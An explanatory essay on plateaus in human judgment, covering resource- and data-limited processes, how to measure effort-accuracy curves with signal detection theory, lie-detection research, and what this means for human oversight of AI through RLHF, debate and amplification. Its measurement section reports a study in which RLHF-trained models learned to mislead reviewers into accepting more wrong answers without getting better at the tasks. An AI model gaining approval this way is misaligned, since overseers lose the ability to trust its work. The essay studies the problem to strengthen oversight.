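# When more effort does not improve human judgment, and what that means for overseeing AI

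## Effort, accuracy and the human check on AI

People who want to make a better judgment usually put in more effort. They take longer, train, gather information or ask a colleague, and this often works. Someone who multiplies 4,738 by 6,295 in ten seconds will probably get it wrong, but with a pencil and five minutes they will probably get it right. If the same person watches a video of a stranger who says she spent Tuesday at her sister's house, and has to judge whether she is lying, their verdict will be little better than chance, and watching the video again will not change that much.

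The second case is a plateau, a range in which further effort of a given kind no longer raises accuracy noticeably. Plateaus matter for artificial intelligence because developers use human verdicts to train AI systems and check their work, and many plans for supervising more capable systems rely on those verdicts improving with more effort. Whether they improve depends on the task and the kind of effort added.

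### Six kinds of effort

- Time on the item: another viewing of the video, a second pass through the sum.
- Training: instruction before the judging starts, usually with practice items and the right answers afterwards.
- Experience: months or years of doing the job. It often comes without anyone telling the judge which verdicts were wrong. A customs officer who waves a smuggler through rarely hears about it.
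- Incentives: a bonus for accuracy or a penalty for mistakes. These can only work through something else, such as closer attention or a longer look.
- More information: the stranger's phone records, or a program's output as well as its text.
- More judges, whose verdicts someone averages or puts to a vote. Averaging reduces noise, the random variation between judgments of the same thing. It does not remove a shared error, which many judges make in the same direction.

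On the same task, one kind of effort can barely improve accuracy while another improves it a lot. Checking the phone records might settle the question about Tuesday in a minute, after five viewings of the video had settled nothing. The claim that effort does not help is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of effort.

### Resource-limited and data-limited judgments

The usual terms for this, "data-limited" and "resource-limited", come from a technical report that the psychologist Donald Norman and the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1974 and published as a journal article in 1975. In their abstract, which Freige (1991) reprints in *Computer Science Laboratory Technical Report Digest*, they distinguish between mental processes limited by the available processing resources, such as memory or mental effort, and those limited by the quality of their data. More attention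 or time improves a resource-limited judgment but not a data-limited one, in which the judge has already learned all that attention can extract from the available information.

The abstract also suggests a way to test whether a lack of attention is limiting someone's judgment. When a person does two things at once, the tasks compete for attention, which can hurt a resource-limited process but not a data-limited one. Someone who multiplies while following a conversation will make more mistakes. If someone could count backwards during the stranger's video and still judge it as well as before, a lack of attention probably wasn't limiting their judgment.

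Norman and Bobrow plotted performance against resources as a curve, which Smith (2003) describes in *Course Handout*. Below some minimum amount of resources, nothing happens. At the minimum, performance jumps to a base level and then climbs steadily as the person puts in more. It may level off until resources reach a second threshold, then climb again, quickly at first and more slowly later. Eventually it levels off permanently. The region before this final plateau is resource-limited, and the plateau itself, which extends to the most the person can give, is data-limited.

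Anyone who runs a trial can easily forget that accuracy can level off as effort increases, then rise again. A code reviewer might find no more bugs in ten minutes than in five, but several more in an hour, because only the hour leaves enough time to trace a value through the other files. Anyone who compared only five minutes with ten would wrongly conclude that more time doesn't help.

Norman and Bobrow held that "most processes have both data-limited and resource-limited regions", so the labels describe parts of the curve relating effort to performance more than whole tasks. Even in multiplication, more effort stops helping once the answer is right. Effort also helps at first in judging the video, since a judge who hears none of the statement can only guess, but the improvement soon stops.

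Hearing research offers some of the clearest demonstrations, because experimenters can control how degraded a recording is. Knight, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Data‐Limit Account of Release From Masking During Speech‐on‐Speech Listening*, played 240 people two voices at once and asked them to write down what one of the voices said. They varied how badly the voices masked each other by sending both voices to both ears or one voice to each ear, and by filtering the speech into frequency bands that either overlapped or interleaved. They also gave everyone six tests of memory and attention and combined the results into a single score. That score mattered least where the masking was worst, which is the opposite of what we would expect if mental ability made up for a bad signal.

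That result compares people by ability, though, which is different from effort. A more relevant experiment, by O'Leary and colleagues and summarised by Knight and colleagues, used silent pauses in rapid speech to give listeners extra time to process it. The pauses improved recall when the speech was moderately degraded, but not when it was severely degraded. So extra time, which is a kind of effort, can help or do nothing depending on how degraded the signal is.

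Attention and time are also not the only things a judge can lack. Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, compared a person doing a task to a farmer growing a crop, who needs land, labour, water and fertiliser, and they wrote performance as a function of several resources at once:

*P* = *f*(*STP*, *R*₁, *R*₂, *R*₃)

Here *P* is performance and each *R* is the amount of one kind of resource. *STP* stands for "subject-task parameters", meaning whatever the person cannot change at that moment, such as how clear the material is, how complicated the response is, and how much practice the person has had. The benefit of adding *R*₁ is the slope of *P* against *R*₁ while the other resources stay constant (the partial derivative ∂*P*/∂*R*₁). On a plateau that slope is about zero, but the slope for *R*₂ may still be steep. Navon and Gopher apply this to Norman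 and Bobrow's reasoning. When a person neglects one task and the other does not improve, the second task may not benefit from the kind of resource that the first one released.

A resource can also look useless because another resource it depends on is missing. According to Navon and Gopher, some processes need their inputs in fixed proportions, so more of one does nothing without more of the other. In others the proportions can vary, but the gains shrink as the mixture gets worse. If picking eggplants is most efficient with five labourers per tractor, a farm with one tractor and five labourers will not double its harvest by adding a second tractor and only one more labourer. Time and knowledge plausibly combine like this in many judgments. A trial that gave extra time with a Hungarian contract to a reader who knows no Hungarian would show no improvement, but the same reader could benefit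 from that time after some years of lessons.

The six kinds of effort therefore affect accuracy in different ways. Time and incentives move a judge along an existing curve relating effort to accuracy. Training, experience and information mostly change the curve, because they change what the judge has to work with. Norman and Bobrow allowed for this when they separated data limits in the signal from data limits in memory, a distinction that Navon and Gopher mention in passing. If the material contains the answer but the judge has never learned to recognise it, training might help but more time will not. If the material does not contain the answer, neither will help, and someone has to find better material. Adding judges works differently again, because a panel combines several people's curves.

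Psychologists have questioned the idea of mental resources. *Resources*, a critical article, argues that many effects researchers attribute to a limited resource are equally likely without one. Its subtitle asks whether the notion is "a theoretical soup stone", after the stone in the folk tale that adds nothing to the soup. This criticism is a reason not to use the labels as explanations. Researchers can measure whether accuracy rises with time without assuming that mental energy exists, but saying that a judgment fails to improve because it is data-limited is circular without separate evidence about the data. *Dual-Task Performance* covers a narrower objection: a single pool of mental energy cannot explain why doing two things at once often harms only particular processes. This objection led theorists to propose several more specific resources and is, if anything, a reason to keep the kinds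 of effort separate.

### How human verdicts steer AI systems

One common way to train an AI model is to have it produce two or more answers to a request, ask a person to mark the one they think is better, and shift the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. Usually a second model learns to predict these preferences, so that developers can score far more answers than people could read. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training pushes the model towards confident wrong answers.

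*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several reasons raters can introduce systematic error into training: idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning, and moral blind spots. Giving raters more time is an obvious remedy for limited attention, but it is much less clear that it would help with moral blind spots.

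Judging a model's work becomes harder when the model knows more than the rater. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight methods try to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not reliably judge unaided. AISI describes the idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

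In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The method is meant to help the judge recognise a flaw in a long argument once the opponent has pointed to it, even if the judge would never have found it alone. Training then rewards the winning side, which should favour systems that expose each other's mistakes.

In amplification, a person splits a question that is too hard to answer directly into easier ones, answers those with help from AI assistants, and combines the answers. Developers can then train a new model to imitate the person and the assistants working together, and use it as the assistant for the next round of harder questions.

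Debate and amplification both still rely on human judgment. In debate with a human judge, a person decides who won. In amplification, a person decides whether the question has been split sensibly and whether the pieces add up to an answer. The appeal of both methods is that people don't have to judge the original problem well, but both assume that people can judge the easier problem well, or can learn to. Accuracy on the easier problem has its own relationship to effort, which nobody can infer from the method's design.

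### Paying for a verdict on a plateau

When a human check performs poorly, the natural response is to spend more on it, through more time per item, better pay, longer training or a second reviewer. This improves accuracy if accuracy is still rising with effort. Once accuracy has levelled off, the extra spending often raises confidence but leaves the verdicts as wrong as before. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a human check needs to know whether more effort would still improve it.

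When people rate AI answers for training, spending longer on each rating means collecting fewer of them. A thousand hours yields 60,000 ratings at one minute each, but only 6,000 at ten. AISI leaves open whether more time to reflect helps or hurts once this loss of training data is taken into account. The agenda cites work by Masis and colleagues (2023) on how people should ration their time, which holds that it is best to make both very easy and very hard choices quickly. Norman and Bobrow's curve explains why extra time adds little in either case: people already judge the easy item correctly after a few seconds, and they will still get the hopeless one wrong after an hour. AISI also leaves open whether people ration their time this way when they judge AI answers.

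Reviewers may not be good at judging when they have looked long enough, because a poor signal can distort a person's sense of their own limits. *Cognitive aging and hearing acuity* (Wingfield, Amichetti and Lash, 2015) describes an experiment in which young adults with normal hearing listened to a list of words and pressed a key when they thought they had heard as many as they could repeat perfectly. When the words were fairly loud, the listeners most often stopped at six, close to the 5.8 they could recall on average in a plain memory test. When the words were faint but still audible, average recall in the plain test fell to 4.3, yet the listeners most often stopped at seven. Remembering word lists is quite different from judging a stranger or a computer program, so this result is only suggestive, but it raises doubts about any scheme that lets reviewers decide when to stop.

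A plateau does not by itself mean bad judgment, because accuracy can level off at any height. If two answers are equally common, a judge who levels off at 55% correct is not far from guessing, while one who levels off at 95% may be perfectly usable, with the extra review time merely wasted. An experiment that tested only whether doubling the time helped would give the same result for both. High plateaus can also be hard to interpret. Wingfield and colleagues note that researchers have had trouble telling a data limit from a ceiling effect, in which scores stop rising because they are already near the top of the scale. If a reviewer gets 98 of 100 easy items right at one minute each, and 98 again at ten minutes each, that shows very little about what ten minutes would do for hard items. Even 95% accuracy is not always enough. Over a million outputs, it means 50,000 wrong verdicts, and whether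 a developer can accept those depends on what happens after each one.

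## How to measure whether effort improves a judgment

A trial can show whether more effort would improve a particular check. It has five steps:

1. Collect items with ground truth, meaning correct answers that someone established without relying on the judges.
2. Assign effort at random, so that chance decides which items get two minutes and which get ten.
3. Record each verdict and how confident the judge was in it.
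4. Plot accuracy against effort.
5. Test whether the curve is still rising at the largest amount of effort anyone would pay for.

### Setting up the trial

Ground truth can be hard to get. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check AI answers to programming problems and to questions about a long passage. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training on human preferences described above.) They counted a program as correct if it passed a set of tests, 34 on average. For the passages, the correct answer was the one that three to five people had settled on with no time limit. An answer key that people wrote can contain the same mistakes the judges make, and a trial that uses it will score those mistakes as correct.

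Time is the easiest kind of effort to randomise. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) describes an experiment on a public website where visitors tried to tell AI-generated images from photographs. After the first five images, the site randomly showed each new one for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or for as long as the visitor liked. Patient visitors and easy images therefore appeared about equally often at every duration, so neither could explain a difference in accuracy between durations.

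Training and experience are harder to test. Researchers cannot untrain a judge, so a trial of training has to randomise people instead of items. Experience is harder still, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to spend ten years working in customs. If they compare veterans with new recruits instead, any difference may reflect who stayed in the job as well as what the job taught them.

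*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews the ways experimenters have controlled how long people take. The most common is to tell people to be quick or to be careful, but they interpret this differently and tend to drift back to their natural pace. Deadlines are more precise. Another method is to have people answer at a signal that comes at an unpredictable moment, so that they can't adjust their strategy in advance. Reviewers usually know how long they have, so a deadline is closer to a real check. Some will finish early, so a trial with a ten-minute deadline measures the effect of *allowing* ten minutes, which is what someone setting a time limit for reviews needs to know.

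Heitz says that describing the curve requires at least three time limits, and five to eight are fairly common. The order of the time limits should also be random. If everyone does the two-minute items before the ten-minute ones, any improvement from practice will look like a benefit of having more time.

Confidence is worth recording because effort can raise it without raising accuracy, but the way judges are paid can distort the confidence they report. Wen and colleagues paid their programming judges $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $2 for saying they were unsure, and $1 for a wrong verdict with full confidence. A judge who was guessing would therefore have averaged $5 by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues did this deliberately to discourage judges from saying they were unsure, and they warn against reading the answers as true probabilities. An experimenter who wants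 honest confidence reports needs a payment rule that gives judges the highest expected payment when they report their true confidence.

### Discrimination and response bias

Suppose judges watch equal numbers of lies and truths, some for two minutes and some for ten. With the longer time, the share of lies they correctly identify rises from 60% to 75%, but the share of truths they wrongly call lies also rises, from 40% to 57%. Their overall accuracy barely changes, going from 60% to 59%.

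Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two things that could have changed. It assumes that every statement gives the judge some impression of dishonesty, stronger on average for lies, and that the judge says "lie" whenever the impression passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from lies and the average impression from truths, in standard deviations. Response bias is a matter of where the judge puts the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas for d′ and for a common measure of bias, *c*:

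d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

*H* is the hit rate, the share of lies that the judge calls lies. *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of truths that the judge calls lies. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the judge does no better than guessing, and a negative *c* means the judge leans towards answering "lie".

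| | Two minutes | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 57% |
| d′ | 0.25 − (−0.25) ≈ 0.51 | 0.67 − 0.18 ≈ 0.50 |
| *c* | 0 | −0.43 |
| Verdicts correct | 60% | 59% |

The extra eight minutes made the judges more suspicious and no better at telling lies from truths.

Percent correct gives the right impression here only because half the statements were lies. If 80% had been lies, the same judges would have gone from 60% correct to 69% just by saying "lie" more often. Bias can also hide how well a judge tells lies from truths. A judge with a d′ of 0.5 who says "lie" for 95% of lies will also say it for about 87% of truths. When half the statements are lies, that judge gets 54% right, compared with 60% for an unbiased judge with the same d′.

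In the image experiment, extra time improved discrimination, since visitors caught more AI images without mistaking more photographs for AI. At one second, they were right about 72% of the AI images and 72% of the photographs. At five seconds, both figures were 77%. After that, accuracy on photographs levelled off, while accuracy on AI images rose to 82% at 20 seconds. With "AI" as the signal, d′ was roughly 1.17 at one second, 1.48 at five and 1.65 at 20.

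The formula for d′ assumes that the impressions follow normal curves and that the curves for lies and truths are equally wide. An experimenter can't test these assumptions with yes-or-no verdicts, but can with confidence ratings. The experimenter treats each confidence level as a separate threshold, works out the hit and false-alarm rates at each, and plots the hit rates against the false-alarm rates. The area under the resulting curve measures discrimination without requiring equal widths. It equals the proportion of the time the judge would pick out the lie if a lie and a truth appeared together.

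Raters in AI training often compare two answers side by side. As long as they don't favour one position, such as the answer on the left, their percentage correct measures discrimination. It will be higher than their score on single items, though. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.5 gets 60% right on single items and 64% on pairs, so a trial that tested short reviews on single items and long reviews on pairs would show an improvement even if the extra time made no difference to discrimination.

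In small trials, d′ can also become infinite. If a judge catches all ten lies, the hit rate is 100%, which has no finite *z*. Stanislaw and Todorov describe one remedy: add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of lies and truths. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

### The curve relating time to accuracy

In 1977 the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren argued that researchers should measure the whole curve relating time to accuracy instead of a single point on it. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* summarises the typical shape he had in mind as a delay during which people can only guess, a steep rise, and a ceiling. Researchers who followed him usually fit this equation, as in *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*:

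d′(*t*) = λ(1 − e^(−β(*t* − δ))) for *t* > δ, and 0 before that

- *t* is the time the judge has had.
- δ (delta) is the moment at which the judge first does better than guessing.
- λ (lambda) is the ceiling, the best discrimination the judge would reach with unlimited time.
- β (beta) is how quickly the judge approaches the ceiling. At time δ + 1/β, discrimination is about 63% of the way there.

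After two minutes, a judge with λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 per minute and δ = 0 would have a d′ of 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1)), or 0.32. An unbiased judge is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the inverse of *z*, so this judge, if unbiased, would be right about 56% of the time. After six minutes, d′ would be 0.48 and accuracy 59%. After an hour, d′ would be 0.50 and accuracy 60%. The first two minutes raise accuracy six percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, the next four add three points, and the remaining 54 add about half a point.

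Testing people at a single time limit may not show whether they improve slowly or have a low ceiling on accuracy. In an experiment by Heitz and Engle, people had to report the middle letter of a row such as HHSHH, with deadlines between 200 and 700 milliseconds. People with low working-memory capacity improved more slowly than those with high capacity, but both groups appeared to reach the same ceiling. A single short deadline would have shown only that the low-capacity group did worse. A reviewer who improves slowly (low β) needs more time, but extra time will soon stop helping a reviewer with a low ceiling (low λ).

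The equation has only one climb and one plateau, so it can't represent the second climb that Norman and Bobrow described. If it is fitted to reviews of two to six minutes, it will give a precise-looking value for λ even if reviewers would find much more in an hour. It is safer to include at least one time limit far longer than the check would normally allow. Reviews that take minutes are also much longer than 700 milliseconds, so the plotted points matter more than the fitted line.

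### Response times that judges chose themselves

Many organisations already log how long each review took and whether the verdict was right. Plotting accuracy against review time would not reliably measure the effect of extra time, because judges chose how long to spend for reasons that also affect accuracy.

Suppose a code reviewer spends one minute on each file with obvious bugs and gets 95% of those files right. She spends 20 minutes on each difficult file and gets 60% right, where one minute would have given her 50%. The extra time helped on the difficult files, but her long reviews still look much less accurate in the logs than her short ones. Comparing long and short reviews can also make time look more helpful than it is. If conscientious reviewers are both slower and better, long reviews will look more accurate even if the extra minutes did nothing. *We are not able to identify AI-generated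 images* (Pavão, 2025) found that slower answers were more accurate when people set their own viewing times, but for the same reason, the extra time may not have caused the higher accuracy.

Removing differences between people and items would not fully solve this. Heitz simulated a task in which accuracy rose from 50% to 70% to 90% as the deadline lengthened. Within any one deadline, slower answers could be more, less or equally accurate, depending only on whether errors tended to be faster or slower than correct answers. *Fast and slow errors* makes a related point about a simple, widely used model of decisions, in which people gather evidence until they are certain enough to answer. In that model, rushing people makes them less accurate, but speed and accuracy are unrelated among answers given under the same instructions.

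Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues found in *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off? Not So Fast* that small changes in speed were inconsistently related to accuracy in real-world settings. People without a time limit tend to answer once they feel confident, as *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* points out, so there is little record of how accurate they would have been with less time.

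### Too few judgments

Small improvements take a lot of data to detect. Suppose extra time raises accuracy from 54% to 57%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement with the usual 5% significance test, an experimenter needs about 4,300 independent judgments in each group. If the improvement were six points, about 1,100 per group would be enough.

Most experiments are much smaller. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* (Levine, Daiku and Masip, 2022) reports that the median lie-detection study in a large review had 41.5 judges making 16 judgments each, or roughly 660 in total. In that review, results varied widely among small studies and stabilized only at around 4,000 judgments. That was enough to estimate a single average, but comparing two averages that are close together takes more judgments.

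Judgments of the same item are not independent, which matters in these calculations. If 400 people judge the same ten videos, the trial has 4,000 judgments but only ten items, and one unusually convincing liar can shift the result. Levine, Daiku and Masip analysed data in which 50 people judged one another's answers. The standard deviation of accuracy was eight percentage points across speakers but only three across judges, so they recommended recruiting more speakers.

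*Disentangling Person and Message Effects on Variation in Lie-Detection Judgments* later refined this with more than 45,000 judgments and several messages from each speaker. Messages differed in how easy they were to judge, but speakers did not. The number of different statements therefore matters most, and a trial of any other check should also spread its judgments over many items.

A small trial that finds no significant improvement does not show that accuracy has plateaued. With 200 judgments per group and identical scores near 54%, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of extra time still runs from about −10 to +10 percentage points. It is better to decide beforehand what improvement would justify the extra time, then collect enough data to rule out one that large, than to try to prove that the curve is perfectly flat. For the judge in the worked example, detecting the half-point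 gained between six minutes and an hour would take about 160,000 judgments per group, and almost nobody would spend 54 more minutes on a judgment for a gain that small.

### The wrong items or the wrong kind of effort

Averaging very easy or hopeless items with the rest hides the effect of effort on the items in between. In the image experiment, accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%, and the researchers left images above 90% out of their main analysis. Accuracy on some of the others changed a lot with time. Visitors were right about one AI image 27% of the time after a second and 70% of the time after 20 seconds, a gain of 43 points, compared with an average of ten. The experimenter can use a separate pilot to sort items by difficulty, then plot accuracy against effort for each group. The overall figure then has to use the mix of easy and hard items expected in the real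 check.

A plateau in one kind of effort is weak evidence of a plateau in the others, so it helps to vary two kinds at once. A trial of code review could let half the reviewers run the code and give half of each group a longer time limit. This would show whether extra time becomes useful when reviewers can run the code, which separate trials of time and tools could miss.

The last common mistake is to measure the curve on items that nobody has optimised to fool the judge. Wen and colleagues compared answers from AI models before and after the models were trained to score well on an automatic stand-in for human approval. The models hardly improved at the tasks, but people accepted a larger share of their wrong answers. That share rose from 30% to 48% for programs. For questions about a passage, it rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the training and from 47% to 70% with another.

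The judges put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used their full three minutes on the passages both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540. But they were much less accurate, because the items had changed. On the passages, one version of the training raised their overall error rate from 43% to 59%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

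A curve measured on ordinary answers can therefore overstate how well people judge answers from a model trained to win approval. The trial needs to use answers from the model people will be checking, and researchers need to repeat it as training continues. Wen and colleagues kept the time limits the same throughout, so their experiment doesn't show whether the judges would have regained their accuracy with an hour per answer. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign review times for the trained model's answers, and include enough correct answers to show whether longer reviews help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones or only make them more suspicious.

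## Judging whether people are lying

Psychologists usually test lie detection by asking some volunteers to lie and others to tell the truth, then showing recordings to judges who don't know which is which. The volunteers might talk about their opinions, or about something they have just done. Because the experimenters assigned the lies, they know whether each statement is honest, which real investigators rarely do.

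Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they wrongly called 39% of truths lies. With lies as the signal, the formulas for d′ and *c* give:

d′ = *z*(0.47) − *z*(0.39) = −0.08 − (−0.28) ≈ 0.20

*c* = −(−0.08 − 0.28) / 2 ≈ 0.18

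The positive *c* means the judges leaned towards believing people. A d′ of 0.2 is very low. A judge with that d′ who heard one lie and one truth and had to pick the lie would be right about 56% of the time. Bond and DePaulo also calculated d′ for each of the 207 groups of judges with enough data, and the average was 0.24.

Accuracy varied little between studies. The best of 292 groups averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but these extremes mostly came from small samples, and fewer than one group in seven got above 60%. Judges were much more suspicious in some studies than in others. In studies where they caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths.

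This 54% accuracy comes from judges who put in very little effort. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, the speaker was a stranger, and the judge had to decide on the spot. Bond and DePaulo left out studies that trained the judges, gave them a polygraph, or let them use records of behaviour coded from repeated viewings. The average is therefore a baseline, and only studies in which more effort goes into the judgment can show whether accuracy has reached a plateau.

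### Experience, talent and incentives

Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors deal with liars at work. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which experts like these judged the same statements as non-experts. The experts did worse by 0.025 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.105 worse to 0.055 better. This interval rules out all but a tiny average benefit. Across the wider set of studies, experts were somewhat more suspicious, judging 52% of statements truthful, compared with 56% for non-experts.

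Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reached a similar conclusion from 108 studies of 16,537 people. Professionals averaged 55.5% accuracy, and students and other citizens 54.2%. Accuracy was also unrelated to the judge's age, education or confidence. An organisation would therefore gain no accuracy by giving more weight to its most confident interviewers.

Bond and DePaulo's 2008 follow-up looked at individual judges instead of group averages, which could hide a few very good judges. The best individual scores were around 75%, no higher than lucky guessing would have produced, according to *Lie defectives*, an article in Science News. Luck can easily produce such scores on short tests. If 1,000 people toss a coin to judge each of 16 statements, about 38 will get at least 12 right, which is 75%.

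*A Few Can Catch a Liar* provides the main evidence that some professionals are good at detecting lies. It reports high accuracy in two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists. The participants watched videotapes of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions. They had a special interest or skill in deception, so their high accuracy could be consistent with a poor average for professionals as a whole. But Bond and DePaulo are sceptical of occasional scores around 70%. They think these scores come from tests with few statements and from only some of the judges or tests in a study. Retesting the same people on many new statements would show whether their skill is real.

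Researchers have studied incentives less. Only about 12% of the groups in the 2006 review had any special reason to do well. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) offered judges money for accuracy, and the judges said they were highly motivated. The study did not compare paid with unpaid judges, but the paid judges who were free to judge however they liked still could not tell lies from truths.

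### Training, deliberation and more information

Training helps a little. In 2016 Valerie Hauch and colleagues pooled 30 studies and found that trained judges scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than untrained ones. If each judge saw 16 statements and scores varied only by chance, the standard deviation would be about 12 percentage points, and the gain would be roughly four points. The gain was larger when the training covered what people say instead of how they behave. Almost all of the improvement was in judging lies rather than truths.

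Some of this gain may come from being trained at all, whatever the training teaches. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes an experiment in which judges improved slightly after learning real signs of lying, but also after learning bogus ones. Hartwig and Bond suggest that training may simply make people try harder. A trial of training therefore needs a control group that takes a convincing but useless course. Jordan and colleagues (2019) ran such a trial of training in micro-expressions, the fleeting facial movements that supposedly reveal hidden emotions. The trained judges did no better than those given bogus training.

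After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent $900 million on a programme that taught airport staff to screen passengers using 92 cues. Verschuere and colleagues cite it as an example of training that has had limited success in improving lie detection.

The results also depend on the kind of lie. Matsumoto (2012), which the training company Humintell hosts on its website, reports that a course on verbal and nonverbal signs of lying improved accuracy on videos of mock crimes but not on videos of people giving opinions. Someone considering a course should therefore ask for results on the kind of lie they expect to face.

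More careful thought may even make judgments worse. Albrechtsen, Meissner and Susa tested this in 2009. In one experiment, people who saw short clips were more accurate than people who saw longer recordings. In another, people who did a second task while judging were more accurate than those who had to explain each verdict. By Norman and Bobrow's reasoning, a lack of attention probably didn't limit these judges. Hartwig and Bond thought relying on intuition might be worth exploring, but doubted that it could improve accuracy much.

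Extra information from the same encounter raises accuracy by a few percentage points. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges averaged 50.5% accuracy with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both. In experiments that tested the effect of seeing the speaker beforehand, accuracy was 56% when judges had seen the speaker and 52% when they had not. Adding more judges is unlikely to help detect the typical lie, because slightly more than half of judges believe it and the majority verdict would tend to be that it is true.

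### Low stakes and artificial lies

Critics of this research point out that a student who lies about an opinion for an experimenter has little to lose. A suspect who risks prison might be more frightened and easier to catch. Aamodt and Custer themselves caution that the poor results could reflect artificial tasks. They think lies are easier to detect when the judge knows how the speaker normally behaves, the answers are spontaneous, and being caught has consequences, but most or all of the studies they reviewed lacked these conditions.

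Experiments that varied the speaker's motivation give this objection some support. Judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths, by 0.17 standard deviations, when speakers were motivated to be believed. Across all the studies in Bond and DePaulo's review, though, accuracy was 53.9% with motivated speakers and 53.4% with unmotivated ones. Motivated speakers also seemed less honest whether or not they were lying. High stakes can frighten honest people too, and a judge who treats fear as a sign of lying will then disbelieve more truths.

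Researchers have also studied more serious lies, including lies told by murderers, people deceiving their lovers, and suspects under criminal interrogation. Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy stayed within a few points of 50% for high-stakes lies, for lies nobody had authorised, and among judges who had known the speaker for a long time. So low stakes may lower accuracy by a few points, but they don't explain why it is so poor.

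### Wrong cues or weak cues

Maybe people are poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars in 51 of them was that they avoid eye contact, which is not a valid sign of lying. Or maybe lying leaves too few signs for anyone to use. Training could correct a mistaken belief about eye contact, but it wouldn't help when a statement has no signs to find.

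Hartwig and Bond compared these explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study how people judge things they can't observe directly. The judge sees cues, such as how detailed a story is or how nervous the speaker looks, and each cue has some correlation with lying and some correlation with the judge's verdict. With a few statistical assumptions, accuracy is the product of three numbers:

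*r* = *R*_dec × *R*_per × *G*

- *r* is accuracy, here the correlation between whether people are lying and whether judges think they are.
- *R*_dec is how well the best weighted combination of cues predicts actual lying.
- *R*_per is how well the cues predict the judges' verdicts. It falls when judges apply the cues inconsistently.
- *G* is how closely the predictions of lying match the predictions of the verdicts. It would be low if judges relied on the wrong cues.

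Hartwig and Bond estimated these numbers from many experiments and compared them with a review of 249 studies of other kinds of judgment:

| | Lies | Other judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (*r*) | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| How well cues predict the truth (*R*_dec) | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How well cues predict the verdict (*R*_per) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Match between the two (*G*) | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The match is already better for lies than for other judgments, and making it perfect would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. If the signs of lying were as informative as those available for judgments in other fields, with *R*_dec at 0.80, accuracy would reach 0.47 without the judges getting any better.

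The match of 0.93 is less certain than it looks, because Hartwig and Bond could not measure *G* directly. They calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the product of the other two numbers. This assumes that the part of lying the cues don't predict is unrelated to the part of the verdicts they don't predict. If those two parts are slightly correlated, as they are in other fields, *G* falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even if *G* is 0.73, a perfect match would raise accuracy only to about 0.27.

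Data on individual cues support the same conclusion. Across 57 cues, those more strongly related to lying were also more strongly related to being judged a liar, with a correlation of 0.59. But the average cue had a correlation of only 0.09 with actually lying, compared with 0.25 with being judged a liar. People broadly use the right cues but treat them as much more revealing than they are. They also misdescribe how they judge. Eye contact had little influence on their judgments, while seeming incompetent or giving an implausible story had a lot.

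People already use most of the signs of lying, which helps explain why teaching them those signs achieves so little. Judging a short statement from a stranger is mostly data-limited. Hartwig and Bond concluded that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently would be more useful than teaching judges about existing differences.

### Relying on one good cue

According to the lens model, people could still judge somewhat better. Someone who weighted every available cue correctly and with perfect consistency would reach 0.36 instead of 0.21. People find it hard to combine many conflicting cues in their heads, so in nine studies Verschuere and colleagues had them ignore nearly all the cues and judge only how detailed a statement was, or how easily someone could check its details.

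In the first three studies, the statements were short handwritten accounts of what someone had been doing on a university campus. The truth-tellers had been walking around or visiting buildings, while the liars had pretended to steal an exam paper and had to invent an innocent account. The second and third studies had 338 judges in total. Those who judged honesty directly rated truths and lies almost the same, with a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Among those who rated only detail, the difference was 1.11 standard deviations.

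The researchers averaged these ratings for each statement and used one study to choose a cut-off for classifying statements in the other. Ratings of detail or checkability classified 65% to 70% of statements correctly, compared with 50% to 52% for averaged judgments of honesty. These percentages come from group averages, so a single judge using the rule might do worse.

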